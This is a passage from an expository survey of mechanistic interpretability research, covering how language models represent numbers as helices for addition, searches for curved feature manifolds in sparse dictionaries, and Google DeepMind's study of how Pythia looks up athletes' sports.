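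Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles because of this built-in error correction. As a preliminary test, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions along the line. For answers below 100, this method got fewer than 20% of the sums right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

Adding angles is harder for a network than it sounds. A boundary head in the line-breaking task rotates a curve by a fixed offset, which its weights can store. In addition, the second number determines how far to rotate the first, so the network has to multiply coordinates:

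cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For 27 and 58 on the period-10 face, this is (−0.309)(0.309) − (−0.951)(−0.951) = −1, the cosine of 180°. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply their inputs together, so an MLP layer can only approximate such products by combining many neurons.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 mainly build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 mainly turn it into scores for the answer tokens. At some layers, inserting the nine-term helix for a + b works better than inserting 27 principal components. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that multiplies the coordinates, so they infer the rotation from what goes into the middle layers and what comes out.

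### Heuristics as readings of the helix

If later layers read from the helix, each important neuron should respond to some mixture of its coordinates. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in GPT-J. They picked the 1% of neurons (4,587) that matter most for addition, which are enough for the model to complete 80% of the prompts with every other neuron held at its average. For each one, they fitted the input it receives before its nonlinear step as

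N(a, b) = the sum, over t = a, b and a + b, of c·t + the sum over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 of c′·cos(2π(t − d)/T)

The coefficients c, c′ and d are different for each term, so the formula has 27 numbers per neuron, compared with 4,096 input weights per neuron in GPT-J. When the pair replaced the neurons' real inputs with the formula's values, the model kept roughly 75% of its original accuracy.

Many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues list fit this formula. A neuron for numbers ending in 5 needs one large cosine with period 10 and d = 5, and a neuron for even numbers needs one with period 2. A range neuron needs a slow wave and a linear term. Suppose a neuron receives cos(2π(s − 65)/100) + 0.006s, where s is the sum, and fires only if this exceeds 1.45. For sums from 0 to 198, it fires only from 150 to 184. A researcher who saw its plot would correctly label it "result between 150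 and 184", though its input is just one wave and the linear term of the helix. A neuron for one exact value needs all four waves to peak at that value.

So the two accounts are mostly compatible. Range and remainder neurons are largely individual neurons applying thresholds to positions on a helix, much as each character-count feature covered one stretch of a curve. Nikankin and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They considered periodic features in number representations a real but partial finding, with many further heuristics operating on top of them.

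Some heuristics don't fit the formula. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which repeats the classification on three Llama 3 models, includes a family of neurons that fire when the two numbers are equal. Their activation depends on a − b, which has no term in the formula. Digit patterns may also need more than a few waves. The same paper found that neurons mostly keep their heuristic when the problem appears in symbols, words or code, though agreement was lower for division. One would expect this if the neurons read the same representation of a number in every notation.

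The fit also comes from GPT-J, which Kantamneni and Tegmark chose for its simple MLP layers. Llama models use gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. The helix for the sum explained activations at the last position less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark noted that some Llama 3 8B neurons plotted by Nikankin and colleagues looked unlike any in GPT-J. They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, and that the Clock could be one of several methods. They didn't fit their formula to the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had labelled.

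Even in GPT-J, the description is long. At 27 numbers each, the 4,587 neurons need about 124,000 numbers, which is about 1/150 of the number of their input weights but far more than the nine columns that describe the helix. The formula also doesn't cover the neurons' outputs. Their effects on the answer tokens repeat with the same periods, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found the details too complex for simple trigonometric functions.

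A full compression would also explain why the neurons have the coefficients they do and how their outputs add up to the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark point to work by Yip and colleagues that achieves something like this for a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The MLP layer in that network approximates an integral by adding up many samples, one from each neuron. The neurons would look like a bag of heuristics if examined one at a time, but a single formula describes their sum. Nobody has shown the same for GPT-J or Llama, so for now the helix gives the heuristics a common set of coordinates, but describing the computation still requires listing them.

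### The errors

GPT-J's mistakes support the helix account. Of its wrong numerical answers to sums, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Suppose the late layers score each candidate by adding up the cosines of the angles between its position and the sum's on the four clock faces. For 27 + 58, the correct answer 85 scores 4.00. The closest rivals, 75 and 95, score 3.81 because they match 85 exactly on three faces and are only 36° away on the fourth. The neighbours 84 and 86 score 1.12. A small disturbance would therefore produce an error of 10 much more often than an error of 1.

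The model's scores for the answer tokens rise and fall with a period of 10 and also trend downward as the numbers get larger, which explains why answers that are too low are more common than ones that are too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry the one, but when its answer was 10 too low, the last digits of the two numbers were no more likely than otherwise to add up to 10 or more.

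Nikankin and colleagues also traced errors in Llama 3 8B to the last step. The problems the model got wrong had, on average, more neurons whose heuristics applied than the problems it got right, but together these neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly. The researchers had expected the model to fail on problems that too few heuristics covered. In both accounts, the model has the relevant information but reads it out imprecisely.

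### Later comparisons

Both studies use models that are now old (GPT-J from 2021, Pythia from 2023, and Llama 3 and 3.1 from 2024). More recent work has mostly tested how reliable the geometric findings are.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, weaken the easiest kind of evidence for the helix, which is periodic peaks in a model's number representations. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A peak doesn't mean that a model can use the pattern. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger peak at period 10, but linear probes could read a number's last digit from its embeddings no better than chance. Probes on the transformer's embeddings scored 85,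 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. This criticism doesn't apply to Kantamneni and Tegmark's case for the helix, because they inserted the helix into the model and saw the answer change.

Fu and colleagues also found that the representation extends well beyond the three models in the helix study. In models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Probes can't show whether the largest of these models also add by rotation.

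They also give a reason why the answer may differ between models. A model trained from scratch on addition develops circles when it has to write long answers in several tokens, where each token is a sum modulo 1,000. When each answer is a single token, several strategies work, and which one the model learned depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The heuristics study and the helix study both used single-token answers, so the differences between GPT-J and Llama may be real, and a rule found in one model may not carry over to another.

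Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, retested the three models from the helix study on two-digit addition and multiplication. They tested 108 quantities that a person might use in such a problem, such as the carry or the last digit of the answer, at five layers each. Wherever the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value) or a torus (a combination of two circles). They consider this a refinement of the helix account. Changing the activations only along the shape's directions, of which there were at most five, had about 61% of the effect of changing them along all the directions the probe had found. The rest of the effect comes from directions outside the named shapes.

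They also tested whether each shape belonged to its own quantity by removing the directions of related quantities and fitting the shape again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the shape was inherited from the related quantities. Part of this follows from the arithmetic, because a quantity counts as inherited if others fully determine it, and the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Still, the model represents far fewer separate things than the 108 quantities listed. Either account can explain this, because neurons with narrow heuristics could also share coordinates. The team still describes the heuristics account as a competing one, so the two haven't been merged in the literature.

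Small models trained only on arithmetic can be compressed more completely than GPT-J, where the helix formulas keep about three-quarters of the performance. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, a 2026 study of cross-lingual generalization, researchers trained models on modular arithmetic posed in several artificial languages. The models still solved the task when the researchers kept only the average MLP activation and five waves at the equals sign, but failed without those waves.

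### Training a model with a helix

The evidence so far comes from analysing models that had already been trained. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Zhao, 2026) instead uses the helix during training. It supplements the usual next-token prediction loss with an auxiliary loss that pulls the representation of each number towards its own point on a helix. In a model with 53 million parameters that saw little arithmetic in its training data, accuracy on sums it had not been trained on rose from 18% to 70%. Both figures are averages over the whole course of training, so they reflect how fast the model learned as well as its final accuracy.

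The gain appeared at every model size up to 1.07 billion parameters and, with a fixed amount of data, grew with model size. Zhao also tried the method on a checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B that was still learning addition. Fine-tuning with the helix loss reached 90% accuracy about five times sooner than fine-tuning without it, and ended at 100% instead of about 95%. The loss helped most when the shape was regular and suited to the computation, which suggests that the helix itself matters and that an arbitrary penalty on the number tokens would help less.

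Zhao then combined six such losses for six concepts, and accuracy improved on all six. Five of the losses used target shapes that encode the answers, which gives the model some of the information being tested, so those gains are weaker evidence about geometry.

The experiment shows that a helix makes addition easier to learn, which is a plausible reason for ordinary models to develop one. It doesn't show that ordinary models add only by rotating the helix. The OLMo model reached about 95% accuracy without the extra loss, and we can't tell how from the accuracy figures. A model trained with the loss might rotate the helix or read it with thousands of narrow neurons, and neatly arranged numbers would make either method easier. In the line-breaking experiment by Todd and colleagues, the cleaner helix by itself accounted for little of the gain.

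Better number representations also don't guarantee that a model learns a general procedure for addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) used auxiliary losses to make numerical structure explicit in a model that still read and wrote ordinary text. Probes could then read remainders of the sum more easily from the model's activations, but the model still had limited ability to add numbers much longer than those in training.

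## Searching a model for manifolds without choosing the variable first

The studies of line breaking and addition began with a known variable, the length of a line or the numbers in a sum. Researchers have not identified such a variable in advance for most of what a language model represents. If curves are common, a search that starts from the model's own features should find ones nobody thought to look for. This search requires deciding which features belong together, and whether a group is one object or several that often appear together.

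### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran an early search of this kind in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Any two one-dimensional features give a two-dimensional picture when plotted together, so they needed a test for features that are genuinely two-dimensional. They call a group of dimensions reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. For example, the latitude and longitude of place names might be independent, and dog breeds that each have their own direction would never be active together.

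A circle is irreducible because, at any rotation, its coordinates depend on each other and neither stays at zero while the other varies. Knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values. Real data never meets the definition exactly, so the team used two scores. The first is the least information one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band around a straight line.

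The search relied on an argument about how a dictionary represents a circle. Two features could describe the plane containing the circle, but both would be active at almost every point. Training penalises active features, so the dictionary does better with many features that each point at one stretch of the circle, and neighbouring features then point in similar directions. The team therefore grouped features by the cosine similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting clouds of points.

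Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the researchers found three circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all arranged in order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from 2023. They had picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye. One combination of the two scores then ranked those circles 9th (days), 15th (years) and 28th (months) of the 1,000, which suggests that the test works, although another combination ranked the months 105th.

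To see whether models use the circles, the team asked them questions about weekdays and months, such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10, which is about chance. In Llama and Mistral, the team replaced the representation of the day with a point on a fitted circle and set everything else at that position to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from another question. When the team tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

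The team compared two circles in Mistral, one fitted with labelled examples at layer 8 and one fitted in the plane that the feature groups had supplied. At layer 8 the labelled circle worked slightly better, leaving the new day's score 2.58 points above the old day's on average, against 2.01 for the circle from the features. When the team moved both circles to layer 6, the labelled one had no effect, while the one from the features still gave a gap of 2.32. The plane found without labels seems to have been closer to what the model uses across layers.

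However, Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multi-dimensional features and couldn't say why. Perhaps they failed to recognise some high-scoring groups, the shapes needed more than two dimensions, the clustering was too weak, or there were few such features to find.

### Activations as a sum of shapes

Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, start from a broader picture of what a dictionary should recover. They model an activation x as an additive mixture of manifolds:

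x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few shapes i in an active set S

Here mᵢ is a point on the i-th shape, and fᵢ places that shape in the residual stream. In a sentence about a hot Wednesday, x might be the sum of a point on the weekday circle, a point on a temperature curve, and contributions from other active concepts. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the usual assumption behind dictionaries. The team uses the formula as a working model and doesn't claim that networks obey it.

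Each shape also has an embedding dimension, the number of directions needed to contain it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of two, a sphere has two and three, and the torus the team used has two and four.

A dictionary can represent such a shape in three ways. Capture, described earlier as compact capture, uses no more features than the embedding dimension. In shattering, the cleanest form of tiling, activity passes from one feature to the next along the shape. In dilution, several features are active at each point, the active set changes gradually along the shape, and the total number of features is far larger than the embedding dimension. The eight arcs of the year are close to shattering, with some overlap.

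The team proved that capture follows if the dictionary reconstructs the shape well, contains a group of k features that exactly spans the shape's k dimensions, and has no two features with a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle, that limit is one third. The proof assumes an idealised way of choosing feature strengths, not a trained encoder. It also doesn't cover a dictionary that already tiles the circle. In the example of the eight arcs, neighbouring features are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.71, which is above the limit.

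To see which outcome training produces, they built synthetic activations from known shapes. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices, in a 128-dimensional space, and made each data point the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They then trained dictionaries of 512 features, with limits of 3 to 25 features in use at once. The dictionaries captured the shapes best when the limit was about four. Shattering appeared at the smallest limits and dilution at the larger ones. This is an easy test because the 48 shapes together need only about 126 dimensions, so they hardly have to share any. A language model has to fit many more concepts into its residual stream.

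### Five dictionary designs in Llama

The team tested the residual stream after layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens of text, differing mainly in how they enforce sparsity. For example, the standard design penalises the total strength of the active features, while TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest. The autoencoders had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and most used about 64, 128 or 256 per token. The main analysis kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance.

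For shapes already located with labelled prompts, the team then added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept climbing well past the embedding dimension before it levelled off. If the dictionaries had captured the shapes, two features would have explained nearly all the variance of a circle, and a third would have added little. The averages across shapes and designs suggest dilution. According to the team, a diluted shape often has ten times as many features as embedding dimensions.

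Part of the excess comes from geometry. A feature's strength can't be negative, so two perpendicular features can reach only a quarter of a circle centred on zero, and covering all of it takes at least three. The sparsity penalty adds more features, for the reason Engels and colleagues gave. A dictionary with tens of thousands of features also has room to give a frequent concept more of them than it needs. None of these causes depends on how the model uses the concept, so the number of features in a family is a poor guide to how complicated the underlying variable is.

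Most dictionaries learned some year features that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that represent the decade. This makes the result confusing to read, because someone inspecting a single feature might label it "years ending in 7" and not realize that the years form a helix. The temperature features in Goodfire's account have similarly partial labels, such as "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the curve.

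The team also found that dictionaries of different designs captured similar shapes but divided them into different features. Feature directions aligned only weakly across designs, while feature activity on points from the same manifold aligned strongly. This helps explain why dictionaries trained on the same data often contain different features, a common complaint against the method, since one curve can be divided in many equally good ways. It would also explain why pushing an activation along a single feature tends to give erratic results, because a straight push soon leaves the curve.

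### Grouping features by when they are active

If the features for one shape are scattered through the dictionary, they have to be grouped without knowing the shape. Engels and colleagues grouped features by direction. Bhalla and colleagues argue that directions can mislead, because features that capture a shape may be nearly perpendicular, and so may features that tile distant parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped features by activity.

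Simple co-occurrence is a poor guide, because features can be active together for indirect reasons. Suppose a feature for frostbite and a feature for ski resorts both tend to appear alongside a feature for cold weather. The first two will be correlated even if they have nothing more to do with each other. To separate direct links from indirect ones, the team borrowed the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. For each token, let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives a pattern of activity s the probability

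p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when features i and j are independent once the state of every other feature is known, so the coupling between frostbite and ski resorts would vanish.

Features that jointly capture a shape are active together and have positive couplings, while features that shatter it exclude one another and have negative couplings. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings, which makes the groups harder to recover. The team fitted the couplings, used a standard algorithm to find communities of strongly coupled features regardless of sign, and kept the communities whose activity varied in only a few directions.

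They compared this measure with four others on features from three known shapes (colours, days and temperature). The couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. The cosine similarity of directions and the plain correlation of strengths failed to separate them. The comparison is small, with three features per shape, and it may be unfair to cosine similarity, because the procedure for choosing features subtracts what the earlier picks explain and so favours features that point in different directions. Engels and colleagues, however, found days and months from directions alone in other models.

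On one of the Llama dictionaries, with 32,768 features, the pipeline recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate communities. It also found a shape that nobody had looked for, which tracks how much measurement error and imprecision a scientific text describes. The evidence for this shape is weaker than for the weekday circle, because the team showed its geometry but didn't test whether changing a position on it makes the model's statements more or less certain. They also didn't report how many of the dictionary's features belong to a recognisable shape, which is needed to estimate how much of the model's computation can be compressed.

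A more basic objection comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which defends one-dimensional features as the basic units. If we ignore the directions of the eight date features and plot only their strengths as eight coordinates, the dates still trace a closed loop, because neighbouring dates activate neighbouring features. The paper includes such a plot for a dictionary of 131,000 features, in which small sets of features formed shapes through correlated activity alone. A loop like this is equally compatible with a circle in the model and with eight separate features that tend to be active in sequence.

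The objection applies particularly to the Ising pipeline, because it builds its groups from activity and then checks them for low-dimensional activity. Only an intervention can tell the two descriptions apart. If the model treats days as an angle, moving the activation to a new angle should produce the day at that angle, as it did for the points that Engels and colleagues tried in Mistral. It is still an open question whether the model uses the shape found for scientific uncertainty in a similar way.

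### Are manifolds ubiquitous?

Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds ubiquitous in language models, which goes further than their search results. Their evidence is nine concepts, which they chose by hand and measured at the last token of a prompt, in one layer of one model. Days appear as a circle, years as a helix, colours as a bowl-shaped surface and geography as a tree. Temperature, age, formality and sentence length appear as lines, and political bias as a one-dimensional continuum. An ordinary feature that varies in strength already describes a straight line fairly well, so only about half of the nine concepts clearly need a manifold description.

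The prompts also favour the result. For temperature, the team filled in the sentence "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" with 150 numbers. When only one quantity changes from prompt to prompt, the activations will almost inevitably form something like a string of points. The stronger evidence is that the string is smooth and in the right order, and that the model's output follows it. The team checked the output for five concepts (temperature, age, years, colours and days) by moving the activation along the shape, and the probabilities of words such as "chilly" and "warm" changed smoothly. This shows that the geometry matters for those five concepts, but not what fraction of a model's concepts are like them. The team's own description of the word "manifold" as partly a hope fits the evidence better than "ubiquitous" does.

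Even where shapes exist, they may not simply add up. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which shares several authors with the Goodfire study, tested this on a model's representation of a distribution with mean μ and spread σ. If the two quantities contribute separately, then

c(μ, σ) ≈ c(μ₀, σ₀) + u(μ) + v(σ)

where c is the average activation, u depends only on the mean and v only on the spread. The team measured u and v by varying one quantity at a time around a mean of 500 and a spread of 100, and used the sum to predict the activations for other combinations. The predicted points didn't match the real ones. The researchers note that some other decomposition might work, and a mean and a spread are more closely related than a weekday and a temperature. But if interactions of this kind are common, a list of separate curves will leave out the terms that combine them.

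A shape can also depend on the model's task. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) tests shapes chosen in advance, such as a line, a circle or a set of clusters, instead of searching without supervision. It projects the activations so that the distances between points match each proposed shape as closely as possible. For prompts about three people and the dates on which they did something, a circle fitted best when the question was who acted first, and separate clusters fitted best when it was who acted in a particular season. The scores for competing shapes were often close, so choosing between them required statistical tests. A search that examines one position in one kind of prompt would find either the circle or the clusters, and miss that the shape for the same dates changes with the question.

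### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

Another way to judge how common curves are is to choose several ordered quantities beforehand and count how many the model represents as curves. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Saksham Bassi and Sharvi Tomar, workshop paper, International Conference on Machine Learning 2026) uses this approach to look for counterparts to the character-count curve in four tasks and three open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. Bassi and Tomar averaged the activations for each value of a quantity, then counted how many directions were needed to capture 90% of the variance between the averages. For the Gemma models, they also took the 20 dictionary features that varied most with the quantity and counted those whose activity rose or fell steadily with it.

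| Quantity | Values | Best probe on unseen data | Directions for 90% of variance | Steadily ordered features, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 1 | 4–5 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–99.6% correct | 1 | not given |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 | 1–2 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3 | 4 |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 0 |

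Bassi and Tomar attribute the pattern to how the model can obtain each value. They class bracket depth and table column as computable from the token itself, and both had one-dimensional shapes already present at the embedding layer. Indentation and table rows require the model to combine information across positions, and their shapes needed more dimensions and formed over several layers. The size of a number requires the model to interpret the text, and its averages had no clear order. Dictionary features for number size often responded to particular values, but none did so in an orderly way.

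The bracket result is weaker than it looks in the table. A closing bracket is the same token at any depth, so the token alone doesn't determine its depth, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe exploited accidental correlations. The probe was at least 99% accurate on its training data but right little more than half the time on new data. The average activations for depths 2 to 10 were also nearly identical, with depth 0 far from the rest. One distant point and a tight cluster are enough to put over 90% of the variance in a single direction, without any curve. The model may only distinguish "inside brackets" from "outside". The evidence for table columns is stronger, since the probe worked on unseen tables.

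The failure for number size is compatible with the helix for addition, because that helix describes whole numbers below 100 in bare sums, while this test used numbers from web text and sorted them by power of ten. The researchers may have chosen a coordinate that the models don't use, as with the black and white discs in Othello. Still, the result shows that a quantity can have an obvious order, and be partly readable with a probe, without forming a tidy shape in the model.

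Bassi and Tomar also looked for counterparts of the boundary heads, which rotate one curve against another to detect the end of a line. They measured how much each attention head rearranges the distances between the average activations, on a scale where 0 means no change. For indentation, the largest value was 0.80 in Qwen and no more than 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's strongest heads kept the indentation levels in order. For number size, Qwen's largest value was almost as high, at 0.72, but the heads scrambled the order, so a head that rearranges these distances isn't necessarily computing with them.

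To test whether the shapes carry the information, the researchers swapped an activation's position along the three main directions with that of a token with a different value. In Gemma-2-2B, this cut the indentation probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while swapping along three random directions had no effect. The test shows where the information lies but not whether the model relies on it, because they measured the probe's answers and not the model's.

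Other work suggests that such shapes don't share a common scale. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined three kinds of ordered words in a pretrained model. Each kind occupied its own subspace, and there was no general direction for "more" or "later". Size adjectives formed the tightest sequence, running from words meaning small to "enormous" and "gigantic". Bassi and Tomar similarly found that the features shared between their tasks were mostly detectors for the value zero, and that no attention head ranked among the 20 strongest in all four tasks. One rule can cover all the values of a quantity, but there is no sign that one rule covers all quantities, so a compressed description needs a separate curve for each ordered concept.

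### Dictionaries with shapes built in

Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping features after training as a workaround, and call for dictionaries whose basic units are geometric objects. Goodfire's block-sparse featurizer, described in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), is one attempt at this. Each block contains several directions that switch on and off together, so one block can hold a whole circle or surface. The featurizer came close to the best possible recovery on a synthetic mixture of shapes, and the team then applied it to visual concepts. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) confirmed that it recovers shapes as single units where ordinary dictionaries fragment them, but found that features still split across blocks. Mixing blocks of different sizes also failed, because features settled early in training into blocks of the wrong size. This is a problem for an unsupervised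 search, which is supposed to discover the embedding dimension of each shape.

Bilinear autoencoders take a different route and let the size of each unit vary. An ordinary feature measures how far an activation extends in one direction, so on a circle it peaks at one point. A bilinear unit adds up squares instead:

z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

With two perpendicular directions and equal weights, z is the squared distance from the centre, which is the same everywhere on the circle. One unit can therefore respond to "some day of the week", and the two directions give the plane in which the days differ. Researchers can read these directions from the trained weights without running any text through the model. A drawback of squaring is that an activation and its exact opposite give the same z.

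*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) introduced the method for this purpose. Its displayed examples included an off-centre circle for the first digits of years, a triangle for different senses of "new", and two concepts that looked linear. A fuller study, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), applied the method to the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. It compared units limited to a single direction, composite units that combine a few directions from a shared pool, and units with no limit. In every layer tested, the unlimited units reconstructed the activations best and the single-direction units worst. Some of this difference is expected, because the less limited units have more freedom to fit the activations.

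The composite units are better evidence of how common shapes are. In layer 18, five dimensions were enough to describe most of them well. Much of the structure was one-dimensional, with a long tail of units that needed more. The unlimited units nearly always used a large number of dimensions, so low-dimensional shapes appeared only when training required them. Across training runs with different settings, individual units matched between 15% and 50%, while the overall subspace matched at above 90% for runs with similar sparsity. As with the Llama dictionaries, the search locates the structure consistently but divides it differently from run to run. The team hasn't yet tested whether changing a unit changes the model's behaviour.

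Dooms and colleagues describe four common patterns among the units, and few of their examples have an obvious formula. One unit places the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another, active on references to the United States, consists of small clusters around each token of "U.S." A third separates "in" before a place from "in" before a time. These shapes are low-dimensional, so a few coordinates replace many directions. But a cluster has no order that predicts where its next member falls, and a description of the U.S. unit still has to list its clusters one by one.

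## Which sport an athlete plays: facts stored as a lookup table

Even line breaking, the cleanest case so far, included recalling that element 13 is aluminum, a step that no curve explains. Many facts seem to form lookup tables. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball and George Brett played baseball doesn't help anyone work out what Michael Jordan played. If a model stores many facts like these, the shortest description of them may be a list.

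In the 2023 series *Fact Finding*, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how a model looks up such facts. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open-weight model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. They chose this task because an athlete's name seems to reveal little about the sport, so the model would have to memorise most of the answers.

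### From a name to a sport

The team first isolated the parts of the model that the lookup needs. For an athlete whose name is two tokens, attention heads in the first two layers copy the first name to the position of the surname. The vector at that position is then roughly the sum of one vector for "Michael" and one for "Jordan". MLP layers 2 to 6 (counting from zero) process this sum, and a linear probe can read the sport after layer 6. Attention heads much later in the model copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

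This left five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. Their input is the sum of two name vectors, and their output can be reduced to three numbers, one for each sport. On a filtered set of athletes, this subnetwork picked the right sport 86% of the time.

Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of the components of this input and is active above some threshold. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan contain the same four names as Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so the neuron's weighted sums add up to the same total for both pairs. If it is active for both real players, it must also be active for at least one of the invented ones. The network therefore has to compute a logical AND that detects the first name and surname together.

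### Two hypotheses about the mechanism

The team called its first hypothesis single-step detokenization. A neuron that computes max(0, M + J − 1), where M is 1 if the first name is Michael and J is 1 if the surname is Jordan, is active only for Michael Jordan. One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the team supposed that each neuron responds to several athletes and each athlete activates several neurons. The five layers would work in parallel, and each neuron would output all the facts the model stores about the athletes it detects.

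Performance dropped when the team replaced what one MLP layer passes to another with its average, especially for connections that start at layer 2. This is evidence against the layers working in parallel, since cutting the connections between parallel layers should do little harm. The team also found evidence against each neuron recognising a person, which would make the same neurons matter for every fact about that person. They measured how much each neuron mattered for nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan, and the effects were almost uncorrelated from fact to fact. Only the effects for the year of his NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics were moderately correlated.

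The hypothesis also implies that the neurons whose output the later attention heads read must do the combining themselves. To test this, the team measured how much more active a neuron is for a full name than its two parts can explain:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(neither)

Here E is the neuron's average activity. The excess is zero if the neuron just adds a contribution from each name, and positive if it responds to the combination. For the median neuron, its own nonlinear step accounted for about 23% of the excess. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had done most of the combining. The team was cautious about a measure built from differences of differences, but the result agrees with the two simpler tests.

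The second hypothesis was hash and lookup. The first few layers would act like a hash function, which gives similar inputs unrelated outputs. They would turn each name into a vector nearly perpendicular to every other name's vector, so parts shared between names would no longer be a problem. A neuron in a later layer could then respond to all the baseball players and to nobody else.

The supposed scrambling layers in Pythia carried information about the sport and treated known athletes differently from invented names, which pure scrambling would not do. A probe for the sport became more accurate fairly smoothly across these layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLP layers also wrote larger vectors for known athletes than for unknown combinations of the same names. However, the layers did partly break up the sum. The team checked whether the outputs for Michael Jordan and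 Tim Duncan still added up to those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, and most layers were 60–70% of the way to losing this property completely.

The team found it very hard to rule out the weaker version that remained, in which the early layers mostly scramble but also store some facts. In one experiment they removed from each athlete's vector everything in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors, and a neuron that detects baseball players still did so slightly better than chance. This result could fit either account, because the removal may have left behind part of a shared "plays baseball" signal. The team realised this only after first taking the result as evidence that the neuron looks up individual players.

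That neuron, in layer 5, was the clearest individual part found. It detected baseball players with an AUC of 0.89, but it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". Replacing its activity with its average lowered the model's typical probability of the right answer for baseball players from about 85% to about 75%, so the neuron mattered noticeably, but most of the lookup worked without it.

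### Treating the lookup as a black box

After six or seven person-months, the team stopped trying to explain the five layers. They advised other researchers to treat the early MLP layers as a table that turns a name into a vector, much like a model's embedding matrix. Researchers can then study which attributes the vector contains and how later layers use them, without explaining how the early layers produce it. The team saw their failure as evidence against trying to reverse-engineer everything in a model, though not against the usefulness of interpretability.

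They also trained networks of one or two MLP layers to memorise random yes-or-no labels for pairs of integers, a simpler setting where they knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked. These networks were no easier to interpret, which counts against the idea that the lookup in Pythia was hard to interpret only because a language model does many other things at once.

Only the step from an athlete's name to the sport seems to need a list. The model's representation of the sport can be described briefly, since it uses the same three directions in the residual stream for every athlete. A probe trained on 80% of the names also works on the other 20%, which shows that the model marks basketball players in a common way. It doesn't show that anyone could predict the sport from the name, because the model had already learned the held-out athletes' sports in training. How the model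 uses the sport can also be described fairly briefly, because the same attention heads extract it for every athlete.

### The memorisation argument

In a later post of the series, the Google DeepMind team argues that this step may have no better explanation than a list of athletes and their sports. They first define a pure memorisation task as a lookup table whose known entries reveal nothing about a new one except how common each answer is.

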